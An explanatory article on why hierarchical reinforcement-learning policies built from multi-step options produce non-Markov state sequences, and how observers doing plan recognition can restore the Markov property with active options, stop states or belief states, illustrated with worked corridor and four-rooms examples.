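# Why hierarchical policies produce non-Markov behaviour, and what this means for inferring an agent's intentions

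## What are a Markov policy and a hierarchical policy?

In sequential decision theory, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy chooses each action based only on the current state, regardless of how that state came about. A hierarchical policy has two or more levels. The upper levels choose which lower-level policies to run, each for a while, and only the lowest level chooses actions.

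Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, use hierarchical policies to plan over long periods. Researchers in plan recognition try to infer from an agent's movements what it is trying to do. They use hierarchical policies to model the agent, and often describe the lower-level policy now running as the agent's current intention. Both fields start from the same mathematical object, the Markov decision process.

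### One level: the Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent acting in a world that is partly random. At each time step t, the world is in a state sₜ, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the world moves to a next state sₜ₊₁. The state is the description of the world that an observer records at that step. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The model is called Markov because of an assumption that *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) states explicitly: the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

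*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) uses an example world of four rooms, divided into cells and connected by hallways. The state is the agent's cell, and the actions are up, down, left and right. An action moves the agent one cell in the intended direction with probability 2/3, and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If the move would run into a wall, the agent stays where it is.

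The last ingredient is the reward, a number the agent receives after each action. In the rooms example, the agent gets +1 on reaching a goal cell and nothing otherwise. The usual objective is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, the value Sutton and colleagues use, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps late counts for about 0.35. Rewards explain why an agent might have one policy rather than another, and inverse reinforcement learning infers them from behaviour. Whether a sequence of states is Markov depends only on what the agent does and how the world responds, not on the rewards.

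In its most general form a policy may use everything that has happened. The history at step t is the full record s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, and a general policy assigns to each history a probability for each action. A Markov policy is much simpler. It assigns to each state s a probability π(a | s) for each action a, and it gives the same probabilities every time the agent comes back to s, by whatever route. (Usage varies here. Grand-Clément reserves "stationary" for this kind of policy and lets a "Markovian" policy depend on the time step as well as on the state. In what follows, "Markov" has the narrower meaning.)

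Suppose now that an agent follows one fixed Markov policy π, and that an observer has recorded the whole history up to the current state s. To find the chance that the next state is s′, the observer adds up the ways of getting there, one for each action. The agent takes action a with probability π(a | s), whatever happened before s, because the policy is Markov. Action a then leads to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), again whatever happened before s, because the world is Markov. Multiplying the two and summing over actions gives

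P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

Nothing earlier than s appears on the right-hand side, so the states form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next element depends on the past only through the current element. The sequence of state–action pairs is also a Markov chain, with probability P(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) of passing from (s, a) to (s′, a′) (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*).

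Suppose an agent in the rooms tries to go up with probability 1/2 and right with probability 1/2 in every cell. Away from the walls, it moves up if it tries to and succeeds, or if it tries to go right and slips upwards. The total probability of moving up is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/9 = 7/18. By the same calculation, it moves right with probability 7/18, and down or left with probability 1/9 each. An observer who has seen the agent go up five times in a row should still put the chance of a sixth upward move at 7/18, provided the agent has not reached a wall.

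### Options

People rarely describe what they do in units as small as a single step. They open doors, pick things up and travel to other cities, and each of these takes many small movements. To bring such courses of action into the model, Sutton and colleagues introduced the option, which has three parts:

- a starting set I, the states in which the agent may take up the option;
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs;
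- a stopping rule β, which gives for each state s the probability β(s) that the option ends on arrival there.

Their example is an option for opening a door. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it. Its stopping rule ends the option when the door is open, and its starting set contains only states with a door. An option may also stop without succeeding. For instance, a robot's option for docking with its battery charger might stop when the robot has docked or whenever the charger is out of sight.

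A policy over options, usually written μ, is the higher level of a hierarchical policy. In each state, it gives the probability of selecting each option that can start there.

1. In the current state s, the agent selects an option o with probability μ(o | s).
2. The agent draws an action from the policy of o, and the world moves to a new state s′.
3. With probability β(s′) the option stops. Otherwise it keeps control, and the agent draws its next action from the same option's policy, now in state s′.
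4. When the option has stopped, the agent goes back to μ and selects again, in whatever state it has reached.

The stopping rule applies each time the agent arrives in a new state, so an option lasts at least one step. Its length is usually random, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes in its definition. The upper level hands control to an option and gets it back only when the option stops, as with a subroutine in a computer program. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, calls this "call-and-return". The option that is currently running is the active option.

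In the four-rooms example, Sutton and colleagues give the agent two options in each room, one for each hallway leading out. Each option's policy follows a shortest path to its target hallway while limiting the risk of entering the other one. The option's stopping probability is 0 at every cell inside the room and 1 at every cell outside, including the hallways. If the agent slips into the wrong hallway, the option therefore stops there too, and μ selects again. An agent crossing such a room makes one decision at the upper level and perhaps six or more at the lower level.

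A single action also counts as an option, one that always chooses that action and stops after one step, so μ can choose both single actions and longer options.

Some natural options do not fit this definition. For example, an option that stops after exactly ten steps needs a step counter, which is not part of the state. Sutton and colleagues call an option semi-Markov if its choices or stopping depend on events since it began, and Markov if its policy and stopping rule both depend only on the current state. If only the typical length matters, the counter can be replaced with a simple method that Klissarov and colleagues describe, in which the option stops with probability 1/10 at every step and so lasts ten steps on average. Options from here on are Markov options unless the text says otherwise.

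A policy over options also indirectly determines how likely each action is after each history. Sutton and colleagues call the resulting mapping from histories to action probabilities a flat policy. It describes a hierarchical policy as seen by an observer who has access to the states and actions but not to the levels that produced the actions.

### More than two levels

An option can also select other options. Bui, Venkatesh and West (2002), in *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model*, generalise this to a policy hierarchy, which is a list of sets Π₀, Π₁, …, Π_K. The bottom set Π₀ contains the actions. Each policy in Π₁ selects among actions, each policy in Π₂ selects among the policies in Π₁, and so on. Every policy has its own set of applicable states and its own stopping probabilities, so all of them are options in the sense above, though Bui and colleagues call them "abstract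 policies". They leave rewards out of the model so that it can be used to track an agent whether or not the agent behaves optimally.

Their example is a building of eight rooms, each a five-by-five grid of cells. The rooms form a north wing and a south wing, joined by a door at the centre of the building, and the building has four entrances to the outside. An agent can move one cell at a time in four directions. Level 1 has four policies for each room, one for leaving by each of its doors. Level 2 has three policies for each wing, one for each way out of the wing. Level 3 has four policies, one for leaving the building by each entrance.

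Consider an agent in the north wing whose top-level policy is to leave by the south entrance. In the current state this policy selects a level-2 policy, "leave the north wing by the central door". That policy selects a level-1 policy for the room the agent is in, say "leave by the south door", which in turn selects a move of one cell. After the move, the stopping rules apply from the bottom up:

- If the agent is still in the same room, the room policy continues and selects another move. The levels above do nothing.
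- If the agent has passed into another room of the same wing, the room policy stops. The wing policy continues, and selects a policy for the new room.
- If the agent has gone through the central door, the room policy and the wing policy both stop. The top-level policy selects a new wing policy, "leave the south wing by the south entrance", which selects a room policy, which selects a move.

In general, a policy at level k can stop only when the policy at level k − 1 has just stopped, and it then stops with the probability that its own stopping rule gives for the current state. At every step, therefore, all policies up to some level stop and all those above it continue. The lowest policy that continues then selects a new policy for the level below, which selects one for the next level down, and so on.

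When Bui and colleagues write that all the policies in the hierarchy are Markov, they mean that each policy selects the one below it with probabilities that depend only on the current state, not on which lower policy ran before, how long it ran or how the agent reached this state. Once the level below has stopped, the probability that the policy itself stops also depends only on the current state. This is a fairly strong assumption about the agent because, as Bui and colleagues acknowledge, it means that the agent refines its intentions using what it observes now, not everything it has observed. Someone who avoids a door because they remember it was locked an hour ago fits the model only if the state includes that knowledge.

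Even when every level is Markov, not every level makes a new choice at every step. Once selected, a policy stays in force until the next selection. In the building, an agent halfway across a room is following a room policy that it selected at the doorway, perhaps several moves ago, and it does not reconsider whether that policy is right for its current cell. The agent therefore has to keep track of which policy is active at each level.

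*Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (Parr and Russell, 1997) describes a related formalism, hierarchical abstract machines. These are small programs that call one another as subroutines and leave certain choices open for the agent to learn. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 1999) presents another, MAXQ, which divides a task into subtasks that each run until they reach an end state and uses a stack to track which subtasks are under way.

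### Three things that can be Markov

The word "Markov" has now described the world, the agent's choices and a sequence of states, and these need separating.

An environment is Markov when, given the current state s and action a, the earlier history does not change the probability of the next state, P(s′ | s, a). Whether an environment is Markov depends on what the state includes. Dietterich illustrates MAXQ with a taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger on a grid of 25 squares. The state includes the taxi's square, the passenger's location (one of four stands, or in the taxi) and the destination (one of the four stands), which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. An observer who recorded only the taxi's square would see pickup attempts at the same stand sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and the earlier record would help predict which. Including all three items in the state removes this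 dependence on the past.

An agent's choice rule is Markov when its selections depend only on the current state. In a hierarchy, its decisions to stop must also depend only on the current state. Each policy at each level has its own rule, which can be Markov or not regardless of the others. For example, an option with a ten-step limit is not Markov, because stopping depends on how many steps have passed, but the upper-level policy that selects it can be.

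The recorded sequence of states is Markov when the current state predicts the next one as well as the whole record does. A modeller can assume the other two properties directly, but this one has to follow from how the world and the agent work together. It holds for a single Markov policy in a Markov world, by the formula for P(s′ | s) above, but usually fails when options last more than one step, even if the world and every level of the agent are Markov. For the same reason, as *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation* (2026) explains, a hierarchical policy cannot be written as a mapping from states alone to action probabilities.

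## Why does the sequence of states stop being Markov when there are two levels?

An agent that runs options moves according to the current state and the active option, but an observer who records states sees only the state. If two options could both be active in the same state and would move differently from there, the observer can use earlier states to work out which one is running, and so predict the next state better than from the current state alone.

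### The statements of 1999 and 2002

Sutton and colleagues write that even if a policy over options, μ, and all the options it selects are Markov, the flat policy is "unlikely to be Markov" when any of the options lasts more than one step. The agent's action depends on the option it is following as well as on the state. That option depends stochastically on everything that has happened since the agent began to follow μ.

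Their illustration, given in a footnote, is that the options for picking up an object and for putting it down may call for different actions in the same intermediate state. Suppose the state consists of the positions of a robot's hand and a cup, and the hand is holding the cup ten centimetres above a table. The hand goes up under the first option and down under the second. The positions are the same in both cases, but a moment earlier the cup was nearer the table in the first case and higher in the second.

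The sequence of states can stop being Markov even if the upper level has no choice to make. Sutton and colleagues note that running one Markov option and then another in a fixed order generally gives a semi-Markov option, because the agent chooses actions differently before and after the first option ends. For example, a robot that always picks a cup up and then puts it down passes through the same positions twice but moves differently each time. An option that selects other options can also be semi-Markov, even when all the lower ones are Markov.

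Bui and colleagues make the same point about states, rather than actions, in their policy hierarchies. The sequence of states is a Markov chain when there is one level of policies above the actions, but generally not when there are two or more. They explain that an observer who knows only the current state does not know which intermediate policies are active, and these affect the next state. More informally, they say that an agent pursuing a given goal usually behaves in a non-Markov way because its actions also depend on "the current intermediate intentions of the agent".

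An observer who knows the top-level policy for certain may still need the agent's past states to infer its current goal. In Bui and colleagues' eight-room building, an observer might be sure that the agent will leave by the south entrance but not know which door of the current room it is heading for.

The claim about states requires that the past affect the agent's action, as the claim about actions does, and also that the different actions lead to different next states.

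*Hierarchical Decompositions of Stochastic Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2022) applies the same reasoning to a game in which one player chases another across a map divided into regions. A player selects an option on entering a region and follows it until the option ends, so each later move depends on that selection as well as on the player's current state. The paper therefore calls the resulting policy non-Markovian.

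### Lashley's argument about serial order

Psychologists had debated a similar question nearly half a century before Sutton and colleagues. In the early twentieth century, American behaviourists explained sequences of behaviour as reflex chains, in which the sensation from each movement triggers the next. The neurophysiologist Karl Lashley argued against this view in 1951. He pointed out that movements can continue when sensory feedback is interrupted, and that some sequences run too fast for feedback to trigger each element. He also took certain errors as signs that people plan later elements in advance. Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (2007) review his case and the later evidence for it in *The problem of serial order in behavior*.

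Lashley's argument for hierarchical plans is closer to the argument about options. He composed a sentence in which the same sound occurs six times, in "mill-wright", "rite", "write" and three senses of "right". A different word follows each time, so a listener who knew only the current sound could not predict the next word. *Ideas and actions*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reprints some of his conclusions. He held that words have no built-in order and that their order "is imposed by some other agent", by which he meant generalised schemata of action that determine the sequence of specific acts. He thought the same was true of all skilled movement, and his examples of the ordering problem include birdsong, the gaits of a horse and a carpenter sawing a board.

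A reflex chain is roughly a Markov chain of movements, and Lashley's schema has the role of the active option. According to Rosenbaum and colleagues, Lashley held that this kind of dependence on context is possible only with overarching states of the sort hierarchical plans imply, but his sentence doesn't prove this. The word before the sound is also different each time ("my", "it", "conventional" and so on), so a chain in which each movement also depended on the previous word could produce the whole sentence. The example shows that one element of the past is not enough, but it doesn't rule out every larger fixed number. That stronger result does hold for some agents with options, and proving it takes some probability theory.

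### The derivation

Let h be a history that ends in state s, and let the belief over options, b(o | h), be the observer's probability that option o is active, given h. We assume that the observer knows the options, their stopping rules and μ, and is uncertain only about which option is running.

If the observer knew that o was active, the chance of the next state s′ would follow from the formula for a single Markov policy, with the policy of o, written π_o, in place of π:

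p(s′ | s, o) = Σₐ π_o(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

Nothing in h before s matters here, because both the option and the world are Markov. Since the observer does not know the option, the chance of s′ is an average over the options, weighted by the belief:

P(s′ | h) = Σ_o b(o | h) p(s′ | s, o).

*SOAP-RL* (Ishida and Henriques, 2024) uses the same kind of sum for the next action in its method for learning options when the agent sees only part of the world's state.

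In the formula for a single policy, the weights π(a | s) depend on the current state alone. Here the weights b(o | h) depend on the whole history, and this is the only way in which the past affects the prediction. For two options, call them 1 and 2, the effect is easy to isolate. Take two histories h and k that both end in s. Subtracting one prediction from the other gives

P(s′ | h) − P(s′ | k) = [b(1 | h) − b(1 | k)] × [p(s′ | s, 1) − p(s′ | s, 2)].

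The past makes a difference when neither factor is zero, which means that the histories support different beliefs about the active option and the two options give different probabilities of moving from s to s′.

The belief changes from step to step in a regular way:

1. The agent takes action a in state s. The observer multiplies the probability of each option by π_o(a | s), the chance that this option would have chosen a, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
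2. The world moves to s′. This move gives no further evidence, because P(s′ | s, a) is the same whichever option is active.
3. Each option may stop on arrival in s′. The observer takes a share β(s′) of each option's probability, using that option's own stopping rule, and divides the total among the options in proportion to μ(o | s′).

An observer who records states but not actions uses p(s′ | s, o) in the first step instead.

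The first step makes the belief depend on the distant past. With two options, each observed action multiplies the odds of option 1 against option 2 by the ratio of the two probabilities of that action. If neither option could have stopped yet, the odds after ten steps are the starting odds times ten such ratios. In the four-rooms world, an agent with a single Markov policy had a 7/18 chance of moving up again however many times it had just done so. But if an agent that follows hallway options has moved up five times through cells where the other option would have taken it right, it is probably heading for the upper hallway, which makes a sixth upward move more likely.

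With two levels, the sequence of states stops being Markov only if the agent stays with an option for more than one step. If it used μ to choose an option before every action, the probability that it was using option o would be μ(o | s), whatever had happened before, and the sum would depend only on s. *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation* gives this policy as Σ_o μ(o | s) π_o(a | s) and notes that it is Markov but generally earns a different expected reward from the hierarchical policy with the same μ and options.

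*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), a paper on training robots to copy demonstrations, gives a simple example of the effect of commitment. An agent on a line chooses left or right at random at the first step and repeats that move until the episode ends. If its starting points are spread evenly, an observer who sees it in the middle of the line can't tell which way it will go next, unless they also saw its previous position, in which case they know for certain. One past step is enough in this case because the agent never changes direction.

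### A corridor with five cells

A corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and the agent has two options. Option R takes the agent towards cell 5. In cells 2, 3 and 4, it moves the agent right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2. It ends when the agent reaches cell 5, where the agent selects option L. In the same cells, option L moves the agent left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. It ends when the agent reaches cell 1, where the agent selects option R. From either end cell, the agent can only move inward. The agent therefore goes back and forth forever, with occasional steps in the wrong direction.

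Here the options' policies are random and every move succeeds, so a record of the cells is also a record of the actions. The sequence of cells would be the same if option R always tried to go right and the world made the attempt fail one time in five. But in that case, an observer who could record the attempts would know the active option after seeing one.

Every part of this agent is Markov. R and L choose each action based only on the current cell, and the upper level has a fixed choice at each end. The question is how likely the agent is to go from cell 3 to cell 4.

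To answer that question, the observer needs to know how often each option is active in each cell in the long run. We can count visits over a period in which the agent is in cell 3 with R active 100 times.

- The agent can reach cell 4 with R active only from cell 3, by a move to the right, so this happens 0.8 × 100 = 80 times.
- It reaches cell 3 with R active either from cell 4, by a wrong move, which happens 0.2 × 80 = 16 times, or from cell 2. The other 84 visits must come from cell 2. Since R moves right from there with probability 0.8, the agent is in cell 2 with R active 84 / 0.8 = 105 times.
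- It reaches cell 2 with R active from cell 3, by a wrong move, 20 times. The other 85 visits come from cell 1.

The counts for L follow by symmetry.

| Active option | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 85 | 105 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 80 | 100 | 105 | 85 |

(A visit to an end cell counts under the option that the agent selects there.)

Suppose first that the observer knows only that the agent is in cell 3. The two options are equally likely, so the chance that the next cell is 4 is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

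Now suppose the observer also knows that the previous cell was 2. The agent moves from cell 2 to cell 3 on 84 of the 105 visits with R active and on 16 of the 80 visits with L active. R is therefore active in 84 of the 100 arrivals at cell 3 from cell 2, and the chance that the next cell is 4 is 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.704. The prediction has changed even though the current cell is the same, so the sequence of cells is not Markov.

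A longer record lets the observer predict the next move even better. If the last end cell the agent visited was cell 1, it selected R there, and R must still be active because it stops only at cell 5. The chance of moving to cell 4 is then 0.8. If the last end cell visited was cell 5, the chance is 0.2. States before the last visit to an end cell don't change these probabilities.

The corridor also shows that the current state can provide some information about the active option. R is active in 105 of the 185 visits to cell 2 (57%), so the cell by itself is weak evidence for R. Bui and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their reason when they write that the current state provides no information about the intermediate policies. The sequence fails to be Markov because the current state leaves some doubt about which option is active, and the past can reduce that doubt.

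### Why no fixed number of past cells is enough

One earlier cell improves the prediction, but even two or three may not make it as accurate as the full history would. Suppose the last three cells were 3, 2, 3, so the agent moved left and then right. R makes these moves with probability 0.2 × 0.8, and L with probability 0.8 × 0.2. Both products are 0.16, so the moves don't favour either option. The options were equally likely at the first visit to cell 3, so they are equally likely now, and the chance of moving to cell 4 is back to 0.5.

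The observer was more confident with the record 2, 3 than with the longer record 3, 2, 3 because the shorter record's prediction of 0.704 is an average over the ways the agent could have reached cell 2. In 68% of cases it came from cell 1, which makes R certain and the chance 0.8. In the other 32% it came from cell 3, and the chance is 0.5. The average is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.704. The third cell from the end shows which case applies, and sometimes it is the less informative case.

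The record 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 adds one more move in each direction, and these cancel in the same way, as does every further repetition. Each move to the right from an inner cell multiplies the odds of R against L by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each move to the left divides them by 4. A record that begins and ends in cell 3 without reaching an end contains as many moves to the left as to the right, so it leaves the odds at one to one however long it is.

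This rules out any fixed window of past cells. Choose a window of any length, and compare these two records:

- 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, …, 2, 3
- 5, 4, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, …, 2, 3

If the repetition goes on long enough, both records look the same inside the window. But after the first record, R is active and the agent moves to cell 4 with probability 0.8, while after the second, L is active and the probability is 0.2. An observer who sees only the window must make the same prediction in both cases. The best prediction is 0.5 if the window begins in cell 3 and 0.704 if it begins in cell 2, and both values are wrong for both records. Both records can occur however long the window is.

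Long stretches without an end cell are rare. Under either option, an agent in cell 3 has a 0.32 probability of being back there two steps later without having touched an end. Only about 10% of visits to cell 3 therefore come after four or more steps without an end cell. A modest window would usually be enough for this agent, though no such window could be enough every time.

### How much the past is worth

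The gain from knowing the past can be measured in bits. If the agent goes one way with probability p and the other way with probability 1 − p, the uncertainty about its move is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 bits when the move is certain. The table shows this value for the agent in cell 3.

| What the observer knows | Chance that R is active | Chance that the next cell is 4 | Uncertainty about the move (bits) |
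|---|---|---|---|
| Current cell only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Previous cell was 2 | 0.84 | 0.704 | 0.876 |
| Last three cells were 3, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Last end visited was 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.722 |
| Last end visited was 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.722 |

At cell 3, knowing the history back to the last end cell reduces the uncertainty about the next move from 1 bit to 0.722 bits. The remaining 0.722 bits come from the random choices within each option, so more history can't remove them. Averaged over all five cells in the long run, the uncertainty is about 0.77 bits for an observer who knows only the current cell, and about 0.56 bits for one who also knows which end the agent visited last.

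## When does the current state suffice, and what must be added when it does not?

Both founding papers hedge, Sutton and colleagues with the word "unlikely" and Bui and colleagues with "generally", because some agents with options do produce Markov behaviour. The formula for the next state shows which agents these are:

P(s′ | h) = Σ_o b(o | h) p(s′ | s, o).

The sequence of states is Markov if, for each state s, this sum is the same for every history h that ends in s. That happens if every such history supports the same belief, or if the options have the same effects in s, so that the belief makes no difference.

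### The exceptions

In the simplest case where the current state suffices, the agent selects a new option before every action. Its flat policy is then Markov because the belief over options is always μ(o | s). This includes agents whose options all last one step and agents whose options could last longer but who ignore the stopping rules.

Suppose instead that only one option, f(s), can be active in each state s. Then the observer always knows which option is running, and the flat policy is the policy of f(s). For example, an agent might go round the four rooms clockwise, always heading for the next hallway. Its options last many steps, but its past doesn't improve predictions because the current room determines the option. This condition can fail even if μ makes a fixed choice in each state. The corridor agent's choice was fixed at each end, but both of its options passed through the same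 inner cells, so those cells didn't identify the option.

A third exception arises when all the options that can be active in s give each next state the same probability, q(s′ | s). The beliefs add up to 1, so the sum is q(s′ | s). This can happen even when the options choose different actions. In the top left-hand corner of one of the four rooms, an agent trying to go up and an agent trying to go left both stay put with probability 7/9, and both slip right or down with probability 1/9 each. If two options differ only in that corner, the sequence of states is Markov. The flat policy usually isn't Markov, because earlier actions in the corner help to predict the next one.

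These conditions apply state by state, so an agent can meet one of them in some states and another elsewhere. The sequence of states can also be Markov when options last many steps, share states and have different effects. Suppose a path leads from a house to a fork. At the house, the agent chooses between the two branches with equal probability, and it walks the path in the same way under either option. Each branch leads back to the house by its own track, and there the agent chooses again. At the fork, the observer assigns probability one half to each branch, whatever happened on earlier trips, so the sequence of states is Markov even though the agent made its decision long before the fork. If the agent kept to the left of the path when it meant to turn left, and the state included its position across the path, the sequence would no longer be Markov.

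An agent whose options last one step, or never share a state, will stay Markov if its action probabilities change slightly. The other cases in which a hierarchical agent is Markov require exact equalities between probabilities, which a small change in one option will usually break.

### Interruption

An agent can interrupt an option before it ends. Let Q(s, o) be the expected discounted reward if the agent continues with option o in state s and follows μ afterwards, and let V(s) be the expected discounted reward if it selects a new option in s instead. Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent that interrupts its option whenever Q(s, o) is less than V(s) earns at least as much from every starting state as an agent that never interrupts, and more from any state in which it has some chance of interrupting later.

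In one example, an agent crosses a plane using seven options, each of which takes it straight to a landmark. The best route that runs every option to its end takes 600 steps. When the agent can interrupt options early, it cuts the corners and arrives in 474 steps. The best possible route, planned in single small movements, takes 425.

At the extreme, the agent reconsiders at every step and switches to whichever option has the highest value in the current state. It still uses the options to work out these values, but its flat policy is Markov, provided that it breaks ties based only on the current state.

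Under milder forms of interruption, behaviour still depends partly on history. Suppose an agent enters a region where one option has value 1, the other has value 0, and μ selects each with probability 1/2, so V is 0.5. At each step, the agent drops the worse option if it is active and draws again, but it keeps the better one. The probability that the better option is active is 1/2 on entry, 3/4 one step later and 7/8 a step after that. An observer who knows how long the agent has been in the region can therefore predict its next move better than one who knows only the current state.

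The memory comes from persistence, meaning that the agent follows an option partly because it was already following it. The fork shows that persistence alone isn't enough for the past to matter. Reconsidering often doesn't remove the memory if the agent takes its current option into account, for example by applying a penalty for switching.

### Adding the active options to the state

When no exception applies, the most direct repair is to add what is missing. The pair process is the sequence of states taken together with the active options at every level. With two levels, the agent passes from the pair (s, o) to the pair (s′, o′) with probability

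p(s′ | s, o) × [(1 − β_o(s′)) 1(o′ = o) + β_o(s′) μ(o′ | s′)],

where β_o is the stopping rule of o, and 1(o′ = o) equals 1 if the option is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The first term in the brackets covers an option that continues, and the second covers an option that stops and makes way for a new selection. Nothing earlier than (s, o) appears, so the pair process is Markov. The argument extends to more levels, since each policy stops and selects according to the current state once the level below has stopped.

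This repair assumes that the options are Markov. If an option stops after ten steps, the pair process must also include a step counter, which multiplies the number of pairs for that option by up to ten.

The number of pairs can grow exponentially with the number of levels. If each of K levels has n policies, up to nᴷ combinations can be active in each state. Murphy (2002), in *Representing hierarchical POMDPs as DBNs, with applications to mobile robot navigation*, finds the same growth in hierarchical hidden Markov models, where each unobserved state at one level can call a chain of states at the level below. In the eight-room building of Bui and colleagues, an agent in a given cell has one of four room policies, one of three wing policies and one of four top-level policies, which gives up to 48 combinations. The building has 200 cells, so there are up to 9,600 pairs. Adding a level with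 only four policies could raise this to 38,400. Many hierarchies rule out some combinations, which slows the growth.

Murphy points out that if the corridors on every floor of a building have the same layout, one lower-level model can serve them all. This reduces the number of probabilities that a modeller has to specify or learn, but not the number of joint states, because the agent can still be on any floor.

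The pair process is also of limited use to an outside observer, who can't record the active options as the agent's programmer can. Murphy notes that an observer can't directly see even the end of a lower-level process.

### When merging pairs keeps the Markov property

An observer who records only states merges all the pairs that have the same state. Probability theorists studied such mergers long before anyone defined options. *On Chains of Infinite Order* (1955) calls the result a "grouped Markov chain" and notes that it is "in general not Markovian". Burke and Rosenblatt examined when the merged chain is Markov in *A Markovian function of a Markov chain* (1958), and John Kemeny and Laurie Snell coined the term "lumpability" for this property.

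*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates Kemeny and Snell's theorem. A chain is lumpable with respect to a set of groups if and only if, for any groups A and B, every member of A has the same probability of moving into B. Their example is the weather in the Land of Oz, where each day is rainy, nice or snowy. A nice day has probability 1/4 after either a rainy or a snowy day, so merging rain and snow into "bad weather" leaves a Markov chain. Merging rain and nice weather does not meet this condition, because snow has probability 1/4 after a rainy day but 1/2 after a nice day.

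For an agent with options, each group contains all the pairs with the same state. Kemeny and Snell's condition then requires every option that can be active in s to give s′ the same probability. A state meets this condition if the options that can be active there have identical effects, or if there is only one such option.

For one-step options and the path with a fork, the Markov property depends on how the agent starts. Crane, Holroyd and Russell (2026), in *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain*, call a merger a strong lumping if it meets Kemeny and Snell's condition, and a weak lumping if it gives a Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities from at least one starting distribution. Suppose the observer first sees the agent at the fork, and other evidence gives a probability of 0.9 that it has chosen the left branch. The first prediction for that branch is 0.9 and all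 later ones are 0.5, so no single transition probability fits. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives the general result that if strong lumpability fails, the merged sequence is non-Markov from at least some starting distributions.

Crane and colleagues also discuss exact lumpings, a special kind of weak lumping associated with Jim Pitman and Chris Rogers. In an exact lumping, the current group alone determines the probability of each of its members. For an agent with options, this means the belief over options depends only on the current state. One-step options and the fork both qualify if the agent draws its first option from μ.

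The sum over options stays constant under strong lumping because the options have equal effects, and under exact lumping because the histories support equal beliefs. With three or more options, two histories can also give the same sum while supporting different beliefs about options with different effects. According to Crane and colleagues, Gurvits and Ledoux gave an algebraic characterisation of weak lumpability for all finite chains in 2005. In principle, a modeller can therefore calculate whether a finite hierarchy can produce a Markov sequence of states.

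### Recording only the states where options stop

A different repair is to record less. Each time an option stops, the agent is in some state s and selects a new option with probability μ(o | s). Let F(s″, k | s, o) be the probability that option o, started in s, stops in s″ after k steps. The next stop is then in s″ with probability

Σ_o μ(o | s) Σ_k F(s″, k | s, o).

This depends only on s, so the states at which options stop form a Markov chain. Bui and colleagues trace the result to Forestier and Varaiya, who proved it in 1978 for a two-layer controller whose lower policies stop at certain states. Haurie (1982) showed that such a scheme can also be built from existing results on Markov renewal processes, which have random waiting times between transitions.

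Sutton and colleagues prove a more general version. If an agent in any MDP chooses from a fixed set of options and runs each one to its end, its choices form a semi-Markov decision process, in which each choice takes a variable amount of time. The state where an option stops, the time it takes and the reward earned on the way depend only on the option and the state in which it began. This holds even for semi-Markov options, such as one with a ten-step limit, because their counters restart with each selection.

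The result lets an agent plan over many actions at a time. In the four-rooms world with a goal in a hallway, planning with single actions extended accurate values by one cell per round of calculation. With hallway options, two rounds gave accurate values for every cell.

The drawback for an observer is that this record leaves out every move between stops. In the corridor it would be 1, 5, 1, 5 and so on, which is perfectly predictable but gives no information about an agent in the middle. The observer also has to know when options stop, which is easy if they stop only in hallways but not if they stop at random with probability 1/10 at every step.

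With more than two levels, the observer has to leave out still more states. In the eight-room building, the sequence of doorways the agent leaves rooms by is still non-Markov in general, because the next doorway depends on the active wing policy. To get a Markov sequence, even with the top-level policy fixed, the observer would have to record only the states in which wing policies stop. Bui and colleagues call this a "lifted" model, in which policies at a chosen level take the place of single actions.

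If the gaps between stops are filled in with the last recorded stop, the observer still needs to know how long ago that stop was. Suppose an observer is told at every step which hallway the agent last entered. If crossing a room takes at least six steps, the agent can't reach the next hallway one step after leaving the last, but it may well do so after eight. *Multi-time Markov renewal chains and stratified renewal theorems* (2026) applies Burke and Rosenblatt's criterion to processes of this kind. It proves that an observer can ignore the elapsed time, whatever the starting distribution, only if the elapsed time has no effect on the probabilities of later states.

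### Adding the observer's belief

An observer who wants to keep every step but can't see the options can add the belief over options to the state. The belief update described earlier needs only the old belief, the current state, the action taken and the next state. The current state and belief also determine the probabilities of each action and next state. So the sequence of state-belief pairs is Markov.

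For the same reason, two histories that end in the same state with the same belief give the same predictions for the whole future, so the observer needs to remember only the current state and the belief. In the corridor, one bit is enough once the agent has reached an end cell, because the last end visited determines the active option.

For most agents, the observer must add a belief to the current state. This belief is a list of probabilities, one for each combination of options that could be active. In the eight-room building, a single cell can require 48 probabilities. Each can take any value between 0 and 1, so the observer can't list all the possible beliefs in advance. The list can also grow exponentially with the number of levels, so Bui and colleagues approximate the belief rather than compute it exactly.

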